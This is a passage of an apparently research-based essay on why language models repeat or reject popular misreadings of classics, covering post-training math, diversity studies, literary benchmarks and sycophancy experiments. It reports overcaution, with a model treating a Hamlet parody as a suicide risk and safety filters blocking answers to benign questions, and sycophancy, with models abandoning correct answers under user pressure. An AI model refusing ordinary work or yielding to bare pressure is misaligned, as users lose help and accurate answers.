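new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward/β)

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives the full proof. The formula is much older than language models, and *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces it to statistical physics and control theory.

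In the example, if the rival reading gets an extra reward *d*, the odds of the folk reading against it become 7/3 × exp(−*d*/β). The two readings are equally likely when *d* = β × ln(7/3) ≈ 0.85β. At twice that value, the original 70:30 split reverses to 30:70.

The formula also applies when the reward favours the *folk* reading. If it does so by 0.85β, the split becomes 84:16, the same as halving the temperature would produce. But post-training changes the model itself, so people who sample at temperature 1 also get the narrower mixture.

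The effect of a given reward depends on β. Suppose the rarer reading scores 0.2 higher than the common one. With β at 1, its share rises only from 30% to 34%, but it reaches 76% when β is 0.1 and 96% when β is 0.05. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that the model concentrates on the highest-scoring answers as β approaches zero. A slight preference among the people who rate answers can therefore lead the model to give one reading almost every time.

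A reading can become very rare in practice, even if in theory it never disappears altogether. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that any answer with some probability at the start keeps some at the optimum, and concludes that the penalty prevents collapse. This conclusion is too strong, because the remaining probability could be one in a million and real training may never reach the optimum. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which studies rewards that only mark answers right or wrong, argues that a real network may be unable to represent the ideal mixture. With a small β, training then tends to drift towards a few acceptable answers, or even one.

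It is hard to say whether the reward would favour the folk reading of a classic or the popular correction. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a "typicality bias", in which the people who compare answers systematically prefer familiar text. This bias would help the folk reading, at least with raters who learned it at school. Raters who have read a few articles about famous misquotations might prefer the correction.

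Reward models add their own errors. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) examined surface features of answers that correlated at +0.36 with reward models' preferences but at −0.12 with people's. A high reward is therefore poor evidence that a reading is well supported, or even that people prefer it. No study seems to have measured how reward models score competing readings of a classic.

### Evidence that answers narrow

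In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) sampled ten answers to each of 790 TruthfulQA questions from a post-trained model. On 40% of the questions, all ten answers fell into a single group when sorted by shared word pairs. Sorting them by a numerical measure of similarity in meaning raised the figure to 79%. If a model gave one answer 70% of the time and another 30% of the time, all ten samples would match only about 3% of the time. The favoured answer would need a probability of about 93% for all ten to match half the time.

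Post-training seems to cause much of this. The base version of Qwen3-14B gave ten matching answers on 1.0% of questions, while the post-trained version did so on 28.5%. Raising the temperature to 1.5, which makes answers more random, lowered the 40% figure only to 38%. But the rate was 5.5% for a small Llama model and 1.0% for a Mistral one, so it depends heavily on the model and its training. These results come from a preprint by one independent researcher, who used models far smaller than the leading ones. Unlike most questions about a poem's meaning, many of his questions also have one correct answer, so ten samples should agree on them.

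*The LALA Benchmark*, a test of literary and linguistic analysis, is unusual in comparing base and post-trained models on literary questions. Most other evidence is about how models write rather than how they interpret what others wrote. In *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers*, Sui (2026) had 28 models continue published short stories one sentence at a time. By the models' own probabilities, the original sentences were typically two to four times as surprising as the models' continuations. A model naturally assigns high probability to its own sentences, but the gap remained on measures designed to reduce that advantage. The gap was wider after post-training, and wider for fiction than for more functional writing.

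A model that keeps giving one answer may still have information about others. *Sample What You Say* (2026) reviews experiments in which post-trained models gave nearly the same answer each time someone asked for a random draw, but correctly described the full range when asked for it. One remedy, verbalized sampling, is to ask the model for several answers with their probabilities in a single reply. Liu cites a result in which this recovered 66.8% of the base model's diversity. For Frost, that would mean asking for five readings of the poem and how common each one is. The stated proportions might not match those among readers or critics.

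Wright and colleagues provide the best evidence that narrowing is not inevitable. They gave 27 models the same 200 prompts on each of 155 topics, split the 1.7 million responses into 70 million separate claims, and grouped the claims that meant the same thing. Variety had generally increased since late 2022 in every model family except Qwen. GPT-5 was the most varied model, with an effective number of 2,621 claims per topic, but the top Google results had 3,110, even though the researchers used no more than 40 pages per topic. Within families, larger models tended to make less varied claims than smaller ones, possibly because they memorise more.

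The most frequent claims in that study were general. This suggests that a model may also default to a vague statement about a disputed classic, rather than to the folk reading or a scholarly one. Critics and graduation speakers disagree about whether Frost's speaker chose bravely, but nearly all of them would accept that the poem is about choices. A vague sentence can therefore gain probability from every side of a dispute, while the specific readings divide what remains. ChatGPT's description of the poem as an exploration of "choices and their consequences" fits this pattern, but it is only one answer, and Wright and colleagues did not sort claims by interpretation.

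### When the correction takes over

A folk reading can stop being the majority reading if enough people write that it is wrong. The correction "He never said that" is short and surprising, so it spreads easily through quotation lists and newspaper columns. Writers who repeat it usually mention the folk reading too and call it a mistake. A model trained on those pages could learn both the reading and that it is considered a mistake.

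Post-training may push the same way. According to the web page for Namjoo and colleagues' paper, *judging by the cover*, 25% of the true answers in TruthfulQA open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. This is reasonable for questions about misconceptions. But Evans and colleagues note that developers may use TruthfulQA, or questions like it, as a target in designing post-training. A model could then learn that contradicting a well-known claim tends to earn reward, which works well for superstitions about broken mirrors but badly for interpretations of Machiavelli. This is speculation, and testing it would require comparing models trained with and without such questions.

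Rewarding a model for avoiding the folk reading may not produce a careful summary. Suppose the base model gives the folk reading 55% of the time, the popular correction 40% and a careful scholarly account 5%. Raters can't tell the last two apart, so both earn a reward β higher than the folk reading. The shares become about 31%, 61% and 8%. The correction is now the default. It is still eight times as common as the careful account, because equal rewards leave the ratio between them unchanged.

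By the same arithmetic, models should avoid famous misreadings more often than obscure ones. Suppose the correction makes up 30% of the relevant text for one folk reading and 2% for another. If both corrections have a reward advantage of β, the first rises to about 54% and becomes the default, while the second reaches only 5%. The second would need an advantage of about 3.9β to become as likely as the folk reading it corrects.

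A model's default answer depends on how much of the writing about a book disputes the folk reading. Fame alone isn't enough to make a model reject that reading, because a famous book also attracts more people who repeat it. To test this fairly, researchers would estimate the share of disputing writing for a few dozen books, ask models about each book many times in neutral wording, and check whether the share predicts the answers. They would also have to separate the effect of a well-known correction from the effect of better writing about the book in general, since scholars probably write more about works whose misreadings become famous.

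All four of the classics here have well-publicised corrections, so they can't show whether models treat obscure misreadings differently. The LLMpedia entries only partly fit the prediction. Most of what the models wrote about Nietzsche and Darwin followed the popular correction, as did DeepSeek's long entry on Frost. DeepSeek's entry on *The Prince* did not, although people have been defending Machiavelli for centuries.

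### Register, length and retrieval

The 70:30 split is an average over many kinds of writing. It could arise if half the relevant text came from motivational speeches, 95% of which gave the folk reading, and half from encyclopedias and criticism, 45% of which did. A model trained on that text would nearly always give the folk reading when asked for a graduation speech about Frost's poem, but would usually give something else when asked for an encyclopedia entry. For a student essay, the rate could fall anywhere in between, depending on whether the prompt resembles a school worksheet or a university seminar.

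Nobody appears to have measured how prompts affect a model's interpretations, but they do affect its factual answers. In the TruthfulQA experiments, Lin and colleagues found that instructions encouraging GPT-3 to be truthful or untruthful significantly changed how often it answered truthfully. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites research in which the prompt affected originality more than the choice of model did.

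Length probably matters because a second reading takes up space. A model can describe a dispute in 300 words, but in one sentence it has to choose a reading, mention the disagreement without explaining it, or say something vague. The order of the material matters too, since cutting DeepSeek's entry on *The Prince* to its first few sentences could easily have removed the other readings.

Asking for longer answers does not guarantee more variety. Liu let models write up to 200 tokens on each of 200 questions, and all ten answers to the same question still matched for 33.5% of the questions, compared with none for the base model. However, Liu compared separate answers, and a single long answer can contain several readings even if the model writes much the same thing every time.

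Retrieval changes the mixture of readings by adding other people's pages to the model's input. In Wright and colleagues' study, it raised the variety of claims by about 70% compared with the same models without retrieval. The gain tended to be larger for countries whose topics returned more varied search results (a correlation of 0.73). A search for the meaning of "the road less traveled" might return mostly inspirational pages, while a search for what people get wrong about Frost would return mostly corrections. In either case, the wording of the search partly determines the reading before the model writes anything.

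## What tests of interpretation have found

Researchers have tested whether models can analyse a passage, pick the most reasonable of several readings, find evidence for a critic's claim and reject popular myths. A model would need these abilities to judge a popular reading of a disputed classic, but the tests don't measure how often models give such readings.

### 236 questions from experts

*The LALA Benchmark* is the most relevant of these tests. Seven linguists, two philosophers and two literary scholars wrote its 236 open-ended questions about language, logic and literature, with an ideal answer for each. The researchers put the questions to 17 models, and six of the contributors scored the 4,012 replies from 0 to 2 for accuracy, relevance and how fully they covered the ideal answer. A score of 1 meant substantial analysis with gaps or mistakes, and 2 meant a satisfactory answer that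 covered the required points.

A model's percentage is its average score divided by 2, so a model could score 50% with partial credit on every question or full credit on half of them. Claude Fable 5 came first with 72.3%, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview with 64.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol with 59.9%. The best model that anyone can download, Gemma 4 31B, scored 51.1%.

Models did worse on literature than on logic. The 17 models averaged 45.3% on logic, 35.1% on literary analysis and 25.4% on questions with misleading premises or altered wording. Two were base models that scored almost nothing, but excluding them would raise the literary average to at most about 40% (35.1 × 17/15). When the assessors scored the separate skills that each question required, the three leading models also did worse on literature, earning full credit on 73.3% of the skills in logic questions and 52.5% in questions about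 texts.

As a check, the researchers had a model reword 222 of the questions, collected new answers, and had GPT-5.6 Sol and a smaller model, Qwen3 14B, score them with the same rubric. In literary analysis, Sol gave the answers an average of 83.7% for relevance but only 36.9% for accuracy and 27.6% for coverage of the expert's ideal answer. A summary of *The Prince* that gives only the folk reading would probably also score high on relevance and low on accuracy and coverage.

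### Familiar answers and missed details

The researchers' conclusion that models offer familiar interpretations without checking the wording rests on examples that support it to different degrees.

The best test question has a false premise. It quotes the speech in which Othello says of Desdemona, "Perdition catch my soul, But I do love thee", and asks how the speech shows his jealous suspicions. According to the ideal answer, Othello does not suspect her yet. He is declaring his love, and "wretch", which he calls her in the same speech, was a term of tenderness. The models averaged 29.4%, or 10 points out of a possible 34. People who know *Othello* only by reputation know it as a play about jealousy, so the question can lead to the same kind of mistake as a folk reading.

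Even this ideal answer is open to argument. Earlier in the scene, Iago mutters "I like not that" on seeing Cassio leave Desdemona, and Othello's speech also imagines a time when he no longer loves her, so a critic could hear some unease in it. An answer that rejected the premise and then made this point would arguably be better than the ideal one, but the rubric gives credit for the points that the question's author considered necessary.

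Another question inserts the twentieth-century word "genome" into a passage by the eighteenth-century philosopher Immanuel Kant. The ideal answer identifies the anachronism. Models averaged 50.0%, well above their average for altered or misleading questions, even though Fable returned a blank answer and scored zero. This result is therefore weak support for the researchers' conclusion. Sol averaged only 19.1% on the reworded versions. One of them added a question about Kant's concept of a natural purpose, which drew attention away from the inserted word. Safety filters blocked all of Fable's answers to the reworded versions.

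Models did worst when given Hamlet's soliloquy rewritten in the style of an AI chatbot. All 17 scored zero because none adequately explained how the new style changed the speech's meaning and turned it into a parody. GPT-5.6 Sol took the passage as a possible sign that the user was suicidal and offered crisis advice, apparently responding to the speech's subject rather than to the parody. The two automated judges differed on how badly models had failed on the reworded versions. Sol's scores averaged 0.6%, while Qwen's averaged 28.5% for the same answers.

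In the last example, one person announces a lot of backstory and another replies, "Drop the lore man." This could mean "tell me the backstory" or "leave it out", and full credit required both readings. DeepSeek R1 interpreted the reply as an impatient request to leave it out. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview interpreted it as a friendly request to hear everything, and mentioned the other meaning but rejected it. The models averaged 11.8%.

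Familiarity can't explain much here, since this exchange has no stock interpretation. Each of the two models presented one defensible reading as the only one, and they chose opposite readings. How serious this looks depends on how the answers are marked. Sol's average for the reworded versions was 43.5%, close to the 50% a model would score if it always gave a single reading and always got half marks for it.

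### What the base models' scores mean

The previous section left open whether post-training moves a model towards folk readings or away from them. LALA's comparison of base and post-trained versions may not settle the question. DeepSeek V3 scored 2.7% before post-training and 40.5% after it, while Ministral 3 14B went from 2.5% to 34.9%. The researchers concluded that post-training adds particular language skills piecemeal, without producing a general ability to interpret texts.

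These scores do not show which readings the models gave. A base model continues text, so it may respond to a question by rambling or writing more questions. An assessor would give a zero both to that and to a fluent folk reading that lacked the required points. The gap therefore shows that post-trained models produce much more of the analysis that experts want, but not whether the base models favoured folk readings. There were also only two base models, and they had shorter output limits.

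A better comparison would give both versions of a model the same opening, such as "Frost's poem is about", and measure the probability each assigns to continuations that express different readings. *The LALA Benchmark* cites a 2023 finding by Jennifer Hu and Roger Levy that models could recognise grammatical distinctions more reliably than they could answer explicit questions about them. The same could be true of interpretations, in which case a base model might assign a decent probability to a careful reading of Frost but rarely produce it when asked.

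### How far to trust LALA

LALA's ranking of the models is fairly robust. Thirteen of the 17 held the same rank under human and Sol scoring, and none moved more than two places. But only one person scored each answer, so it is unknown how often two experts would have agreed. The assessors could see which model had written each answer, and the records given to Sol also included the models' names. Sol's scores placed it second, while the human assessors placed it third. That could reflect bias towards its own answers, or Sol may have answered the reworded questions better.

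Scores for single questions are much less reliable. On one question that the researchers classed partly as literary analysis, the human average was 88% and Sol's was 2%. The two sets of scores differed by at least a full point, half the scale, in 20.7% of comparisons. Since the human assessors and Sol marked different answers to differently worded questions, it is hard to tell how much of the difference comes from the marking. The averages for *Othello* and Kant could easily have been different with other assessors.

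The reliance on one ideal answer matters most for disputed classics. If a question were added on whether Machiavelli taught evil, and a follower of Quentin Skinner wrote the ideal answer, a good defence of Leo Strauss's view might score badly. Around 50 of LALA's ideal answers are only examples of a correct response, so the judges had to assess those replies against the question itself. Hershcovich and colleagues recommend using several scholarly interpretations as references and keeping each expert's assessment, because a majority view can discard meaningful disagreement.

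### Choosing a reading from a list

Sui, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) tested close reading in *KRISTEVA*. Close reading means interpreting a text from the details of its language and form. They collected 49 exam essays from an introductory literature course and discarded those with grades below 80%. GPT-4o extracted the students' observations from the rest, and o1-preview wrote most of the wrong answers for the resulting 1,331 multiple-choice questions. The questions cover 11 tasks, from locating a metaphor to explaining how it relates to its historical context.

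The 19 models scored between 49.7% and 69.7%, compared with about 25% for guessing. The researchers say that models still do worse than experienced readers on 10 of the 11 tasks. They compared the best model on each task with the best of three PhD students, which favours the students because their scores varied a lot. The students averaged 65.6%, lower than the best model, Phi-4. They also answered only a small sample of the questions, and two of them found the multiple-choice format hard to get used to. The study is therefore weak evidence that people were better at close reading than these models, most of which date from 2024.

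One task asked which piece of context mattered more to a passage. Guessing would score 33.3%, the models scored between 19.0% and 35.7%, and the students averaged 25.1%. Since neither the models nor the students, who were trained readers, did clearly better than guessing, the answer key may just reflect one essay writer's opinion. Disagreements about classics are often also about which context matters more. For example, scholars who agree on the facts of Machiavelli's life and works still differ over whether the dedication of *The Prince* to a Medici or the republican *Discourses* should count for more.

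KRISTEVA does not test two things that matter for folk readings. It does not test how a model chooses between two defensible readings, because the researchers intended every wrong option to be less reasonable than the right one. It also does not test whether a model will produce a good reading unaided, and a model that recognises one in a list may not. For example, a model could pick the ironic reading of "The Road Not Taken" from four options, then write a summary praising the traveller's courage.

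### Finding the evidence

*Literary Evidence Retrieval via Long-Context Language Models* (Thai and Iyyer, 2025) gave models an entire novel and an excerpt of published criticism with one quotation removed, then asked them to find the missing quotation. The 292 examples came from seven novels and excluded excerpts that gave the answer away or that a model might answer from memory.

On 40 of these examples, Gemini 2.5 Pro found 62.5% of the quotations and a human expert found 55.0% (the abstract says 50%), a difference of only three quotations. The comparison is rough because the expert was one of the two researchers and had already checked the examples. On the full set, Gemini scored 64.7% and the best open-weight model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 29.1%.

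A reasonable choice could count as an error. One excerpt discusses Elizabeth's failed attempt to defend the servant Justine in *Frankenstein*. Gemini and the expert both chose the sentence describing the public turning on Justine after Elizabeth speaks. It fits well, but the critic had quoted a different line, so both were marked wrong.

The models made a clearer mistake with *The Scarlet Letter*. The critic calls Roger Chillingworth a figure of melodrama, and the expert correctly chose a passage in which a "writhing horror" twists across his face. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and GPT-4.1 all chose a calm description of his appearance that mentions his uneven shoulders. The critic had also said that Chillingworth stoops, so the models seem to have matched that physical detail instead of the point about melodrama.

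Skill at this task would help a model check a reading. If a critic writes that Frost's speaker contradicts himself, a model with this skill should be able to find the line about how worn the roads were. But Thai and Iyyer always supplied the interpretation, so they did not test whether a model would notice the contradiction by itself. They also asked only for supporting quotations, and a model that looks only for support could defend the folk reading with the poem's last three lines and never mention the second stanza.

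### Are models more gullible than people?

Other studies have compared models with people on popular myths, and two of them reached opposite conclusions. Like TruthfulQA, these studies test knowledge of facts rather than interpretation.

Koopman and Zuccon (2025), in *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths*, asked four models whether 50 claims were true or false, including one that we use only 10% of our brains. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 each accepted 8% of the claims, Llama 3.3 accepted 22% and GPT-4o accepted 24%. Koopman and Zuccon compared these rates with human results of 63% and 51%.

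The models' answers still depended on the prompt. Adding "I truly believe" to a myth generally made models more likely to accept it. Koopman and Zuccon also had models write passages arguing for and against each myth, then supplied passages from one side along with the question. With passages supporting the myths, acceptance rose to 65% for Llama 3.3, 51% for Gemini and 41% for GPT-4o, but was only 4% for Llama 4. With passages debunking them, GPT-4o accepted 8% of the myths and the other models accepted none.

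Garrido-Merchán and Cirera Tirschtigel (2026), in *When Machines Get It Wrong*, found that language models made more errors about autism than people did. They gave a list of 18 myths and ten true statements to 178 people in Spain and to three models, GPT-4, Claude and Gemini. They report an error rate of 44.8% for the models and 36.2% for the people.

The choice of participants explains part of the contrast. Nearly nine in ten of the Spanish participants had a university education, and almost a fifth had a close relationship with an autistic person. The psychology results came from students, who evidently didn't do well, although they might have been expected to. But the choice of participants can't explain why the models did so much worse on autism.

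The subject probably matters more. The psychology myths come from a well-known 2009 book written to debunk them, and later studies reused its list, so models have probably seen many refutations. On autism, the models did better on claims that the medical literature has clearly rejected, such as that screens cause it, than on stereotypes about autistic people's emotions and social lives. Garrido-Merchán and Cirera Tirschtigel suggest that people learn to reject these stereotypes by getting to know someone autistic, which a model can't do. The pattern also fits the previous section's prediction that models avoid a common mistake more reliably when more of the writing about it disputes it.

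The reported error rates also don't match the study's own results for each statement. On average, participants agreed with the myths about 22% of the time and failed to agree with the true statements about 28% of the time, which gives an overall error rate of around 24%, not the reported 36.2%. Average agreement with all the statements, true and false, is about 37%, much closer to the reported figure. The headline figures may therefore measure how often respondents agreed rather than how often they were wrong. If so, the models' higher figure could partly come from agreeing with more of the true statements. Readers can't check this because the study doesn't give the models' results for each statement, so its claim that models are more prone to autism myths needs confirmation.

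The form of the question can also change the result. Richter, Spitzer and colleagues tested ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek on misconceptions about the brain and learning in *Large language models outperform humans in identifying neuromyths*. The models did better than people when asked directly whether a statement was correct, but they often failed to object when a teacher's question was based on the same misconception, such as a request for resources for "visual learners". Telling the models to correct unsupported assumptions helped considerably, while telling them to rely on scientific evidence had little effect.

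The *Othello* question poses the same difficulty. A model might correctly say that "The Road Not Taken" is not simply a poem about nonconformity, then help a student who asks for three quotations showing how the traveller's bold choice paid off. Tests that use direct questions about a folk reading would miss this inconsistency.

### Why a disputed reading is not a myth

All 50 statements in the psychology study count as false, so a model that rejected everything would get a perfect score. Any model that had learned the popular corrections would get full marks on a similar test of the classics, even if it did not mention Romulus or Nietzsche's defence of slavery.

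Some of the psychology statements are debatable. A thoughtful person might want to qualify "Dreams hold symbolic meaning" or "Psychiatric labels stigmatize and cause harm to people" before calling either one false. Koopman and Zuccon put replies that don't clearly answer true or false in a separate "mixed" category. A qualified reply is often the best one to a question about a disputed classic, so a test would have to distinguish a well-argued qualification from vagueness.

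Hershcovich and colleagues propose having experts make three separate judgements about each answer: whether it contains identifiable errors, how well it connects accurate evidence to its interpretation, and how plausible they find that interpretation. Under this scheme, GPT-5-mini's entry on *The Prince* would lose marks for naming the wrong Lorenzo but could still earn some for its account of the scholarly dispute. The researchers have not yet tested whether experts can apply these distinctions consistently.

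## How firmly models hold a reading

A score for one answer doesn't show whether a model would give the same reading tomorrow, or drop it as soon as a student objected. Some people find that chatbots stick to a reading whatever the text says, while others find that anyone can talk them out of a position in minutes. Both can be right, because a model can hold a reading against the evidence of the text and still give it up when a user disagrees.

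### Four measures

Researchers could measure firmness in four ways:

- Agreement across repeated answers: how often the model gives the same reading when someone asks the same question many times.
- Stability under rewording: how much that share changes when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't.
- Qualification: whether the answer itself admits doubt or describes a rival reading.
- Response to challenge: what happens to the reading when a user objects or produces evidence.

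There is some evidence on how consistent models are when a prompt is repeated or reworded, though not for interpretations. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* had models rank the sentences of web documents by importance and kept the top fifth, or 14 of the 70 sentences in a typical document. Two runs of GPT-5.4 shared about four more of these than sentence position and length would predict, and rewording the prompt preserved 91% of that extra agreement. GPT-4o's extra agreement with itself was less than half as large, so repeatability varies a lot between models.

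*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) compared whole answers from 42 models and found an average similarity of 0.821 between answers to the same prompt and 0.781 between answers to paraphrases of it. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) argues that much of this similarity comes from answering the same prompt. The same objection applies to *Same Lesson, Different Story* (2026), which reports similarities of 0.78 to 0.88 between different models' interpretations of proverbs. A summary that praises Frost's traveller for his courage would share most of its vocabulary with one that accuses him of fooling himself, so someone has to read the answers to sort them by interpretation.

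Qualifications in a model's summary are hard to interpret, even though they are easy to count. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, argues that a model's stated confidence is a poor indicator of its reliability. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found that models were overconfident on average, especially on difficult tests, but underconfident on easy ones. The phrase "some scholars argue" may therefore reveal little about how likely a model is to change its reading. It is more useful to record whether the answer includes those scholars' arguments.

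### Five chatbots and one poem

In *Experiment*, a June post in the newsletter Diary Poems, the poet xpcallahan (2026) describes chatbots sticking to a reading. The poet gave one of the newsletter's own poems, "The History", to the free versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Grok and Perplexity. The poem involves a doctor, a patient called Carol and a woman called Donna. The poet predicted that the chatbots would find a callous doctor and a cruel health system abusing a marginalised woman, and an ally standing up for her.

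All five chatbots did, in almost the same words. They also treated Donna's italicised speech as unspoken thoughts, although the poet had told them that italics meant spoken dialogue. Given a second prompt for a psychological reading that considered Donna's possible agency in what happened to Carol, they wrote less about Carol and praised Donna's courage, but kept the same story of oppression and resistance.

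Finally, the poet set seven comprehension questions. All five chatbots correctly answered the five that required only a yes or no or a quotation from the poem. On the last question, they did not use those answers and said nobody could know who had authorised Carol's treatment to resume, which the poet had not asked. They could find the relevant words without changing their reading of the poem. A model might likewise quote Frost's line about how worn the roads were and still praise the traveller for choosing the emptier one.

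The experiment used one poem, and the poet also made the prediction, set the questions and judged the answers. Other readers might find more support for the chatbots' reading than the poet does. The free versions of the chatbots may also differ from the paid ones. Most importantly, the poet never told the chatbots they were wrong or offered another reading, so the experiment doesn't show how they would respond to a direct objection.

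The poem had just come out, so the chatbots are unlikely to have learned a popular reading of it. The poet thinks words describing a character as poor, unemployed and lesbian triggered a familiar story. That is plausible and easy to test by changing those words and asking again.

### Philosophers who found models too pliable

Ye, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models as Critical Thinking Tools*, report nearly the opposite complaint. They interviewed 21 philosophers at 14 American departments, and several said they could easily talk a model into contradicting itself within one session. One complained of "kneejerk reactions" to objections, and another noticed that trivial changes to a prompt altered the answer. The philosophers also disliked the models' reluctance to make judgements, which one called "cowardly".

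These interviews, in which philosophers with little experience of language models tried GPT-4, are now dated, and their findings are impressions rather than counts. But two interviewees complained more specifically that models responded to objections with convincing-looking corrections that avoided the actual problem. Because a response can include a profuse apology and still repeat the same reading, a test of firmness should compare the readings before and after a challenge and ignore any apology.

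### Evidence, opinions and bare doubt

Researchers call a model's excessive deference to its user *sycophancy*, but not every changed answer is sycophantic. If a model has called one of Frost's two roads plainly less worn and the user quotes his line about the wear on them, the model should change its answer. If the user only says "I disagree", the model has no new information about the poem.

Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, measured the two kinds of change separately in four small models. When a model answered correctly, they suggested a wrong answer and asked whether it was sure. When it answered wrongly, they supplied a reference note containing relevant evidence. The results for TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, were discouraging:

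| Model | Gave up a right answer under pressure | Corrected a wrong answer after reading the note |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.7% | 15.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 51.6% | 17.1% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 36.1% | 15.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 22.6% | 7.3% |

On the other three datasets, the notes corrected between 59% and 90% of wrong answers. One possible reason for the difference is that the TruthfulQA notes came from retrieved Wikipedia pages, which may not have addressed the misconception directly. Misconceptions may also be harder to correct than ordinary mistakes, in which case folk readings would be hard to correct too.

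The apparent source of the evidence also mattered. When Ma and colleagues presented the notes as the user's own opinion, the average correction rate fell for all four models, including from 53.7% to 40.0% for Qwen3. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found that when a seemingly reliable source contradicted the user, models more often agreed with the source. A model might therefore be more likely to change its reading in response to a passage credited to *The Prince* than to the same point in a student's own words.

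Ma and colleagues also trained models to resist pressure. On a fact-checking dataset, this reduced how often Llama 3.1 yielded by 32.9 percentage points, but also reduced how often it corrected wrong answers by at least 48.9 points. Making a model less sycophantic could similarly make its folk readings harder to correct.

Expressing doubt about a model's answer usually changes it less often than asserting a wrong answer does. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), asking "Are you sure?" changed 4–11% of answers, while explicit false claims changed 15–34%. But the effect of doubt alone varies widely between models. Among the three small models in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026), objections with no content changed 0.8% of answers in one and 38.6% in another.

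Expressing doubt is also a poor way to get a better answer from a model. *Not One Belief* (2026) found that empty challenges made models abandon right answers but did not correct wrong ones. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), two small models gave up right answers 41.8% and 43.1% of the time under pressure, but moved from a wrong answer to the right one only 12.5% and 14.0% of the time. The comparison exaggerates the difference, since any change from a right answer is an error, while a wrong answer can be changed to another wrong one. Still, asking "are you sure?" is not a useful way for a student to check a summary of Nietzsche.

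An overall sycophancy rate can hide how often models abandon a right answer. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites a 2025 study that found sycophancy in 58.2% of cases on medical and mathematical questions, but models went from a right answer to a wrong one in only 14.7% of cases.

The best recent evidence on leading models comes from Huang and Zhang's *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026). They asked eleven models whether the narrators of short moral stories had acted wrongly, then replayed each conversation with and without one line of disagreement. Subtracting the second result from the first removes changes that would have happened without the disagreement.

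GPT-5-mini, which wrote most of the LLMpedia entries, changed its verdict 38.1 points more often when a user stated the opposite opinion fairly confidently, but only 4.7 points more often when a user expressed mild doubt. Claude Haiku 4.5 was affected more by doubt (21.7 points) than by an opposing opinion (13.1 points). Claude Opus 5's rate hardly changed in either case. Across ten of the models, the ranking under opposing opinions was almost unrelated to the ranking under doubt, so no single number can describe how firm a model is.

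Huang and Zhang also used arithmetic problems, where they could check whether a change was an improvement. Under most kinds of pressure, Claude Sonnet 4.6 redid the calculation in 70–91% of its replies, compared with 15% without pressure, and usually ended up with the right answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly switched answers without showing any work. A model that changes its reading of a book can do the equivalent of showing its work by going back to the text and explaining what it got wrong.

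### How a model can be both stubborn and pliable

*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) offers a good explanation of how both patterns can occur. The researchers asked a model, Gemma 3 12B, to choose between two possible latitudes for a city. They then gave it advice, supposedly from another model with a stated accuracy, and either showed or hid Gemma's own first answer.

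When the model could see its first answer and received no real advice, it never changed that answer. When the advice contradicted its first answer, the model switched 39.2% of the time if that answer was visible and 85.0% of the time if it was hidden. Seeing the first answer made the model more confident in it. But the model still gave contrary advice about twice the weight it deserved, or 2.6 times when the first answer was hidden.

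Suppose the model is 80% confident, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability, gives a new confidence of

0.8 × 0.3 / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 0.63

Given contrary advice, an ideal reasoner would lose 17 points of confidence and keep its answer. A model that reacted twice as strongly would fall to about 46% and switch. Seeing its own earlier answer adds about 21 points, however, so it would return to 67% and keep the answer. Without contrary advice, only this boost applies, and the model looks immovable. These figures apply averages from the experiment to an invented case, and real answers would vary around them.

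The five chatbots were in a similar position. They could see their earlier readings, and the poet hadn't proposed a different one. The philosophers raised objections, which models tend to give too much weight.

The strength of the original preference also matters. Huang and Zhang found that an opposing opinion had an effect about 40 points larger when a model's repeated answers were almost evenly split than when they all agreed. A reading that a model gives 55% of the time should therefore be much easier to change than one it gives 99% of the time. But Claude Sonnet 5's answers still moved by 17.5 points on moral questions it had answered the same way all 21 times.

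*Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) reaches a compatible conclusion from experiments on moral reasoning. It treats yielding and resisting as two results of the same belief-updating process. Nobody seems to have tested any of this on readings of a classic, where the user's objection may not point to a single alternative. A model told that its reading of Machiavelli is wrong could adopt Strauss's, Skinner's or Berlin's, or just add a "perhaps" to its own.

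### A test for the four classics

A proper test would start with three kinds of prompt. A neutral prompt might ask for a three-sentence summary of *The Prince*. A leading prompt would suggest an answer, such as "Isn't *The Prince* about the ends justifying the means?" A false-premise question would presuppose the folk reading, as LALA's *Othello* question does with jealousy. For Frost, it could ask which lines show that the traveller chose the emptier road.

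Coders would then sort each answer into one of four groups: the folk reading, the popular correction, a single scholarly reading, or several readings. They would need a fifth group for answers too vague to classify, such as "a poem about choices".

Next, the researchers would replay each conversation with different follow-ups. In one, the user would ask for the summary again, to show how often the reading changes without any challenge. In others, the user would say "I disagree", state a rival reading as their own opinion, or quote a passage that contradicts the model's reading. Quoting an irrelevant passage from the same book would show whether the model responds to the content of a quotation or merely to being given one.

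The contrary passage has to depend on the model's answer, because popular corrections also omit inconvenient evidence:

| Work or author | Passage to quote against the folk reading | Passage to quote against the popular correction |
|---|---|---|
| *The Prince* | Agathocles gained power but not glory | A prince must know how to do evil when he has to |
| Nietzsche | Europe might benefit from expelling antisemites | A healthy aristocracy accepts slavery with a good conscience |
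| Darwin | Madeira's weakest fliers survived best | Human competition should remain open |
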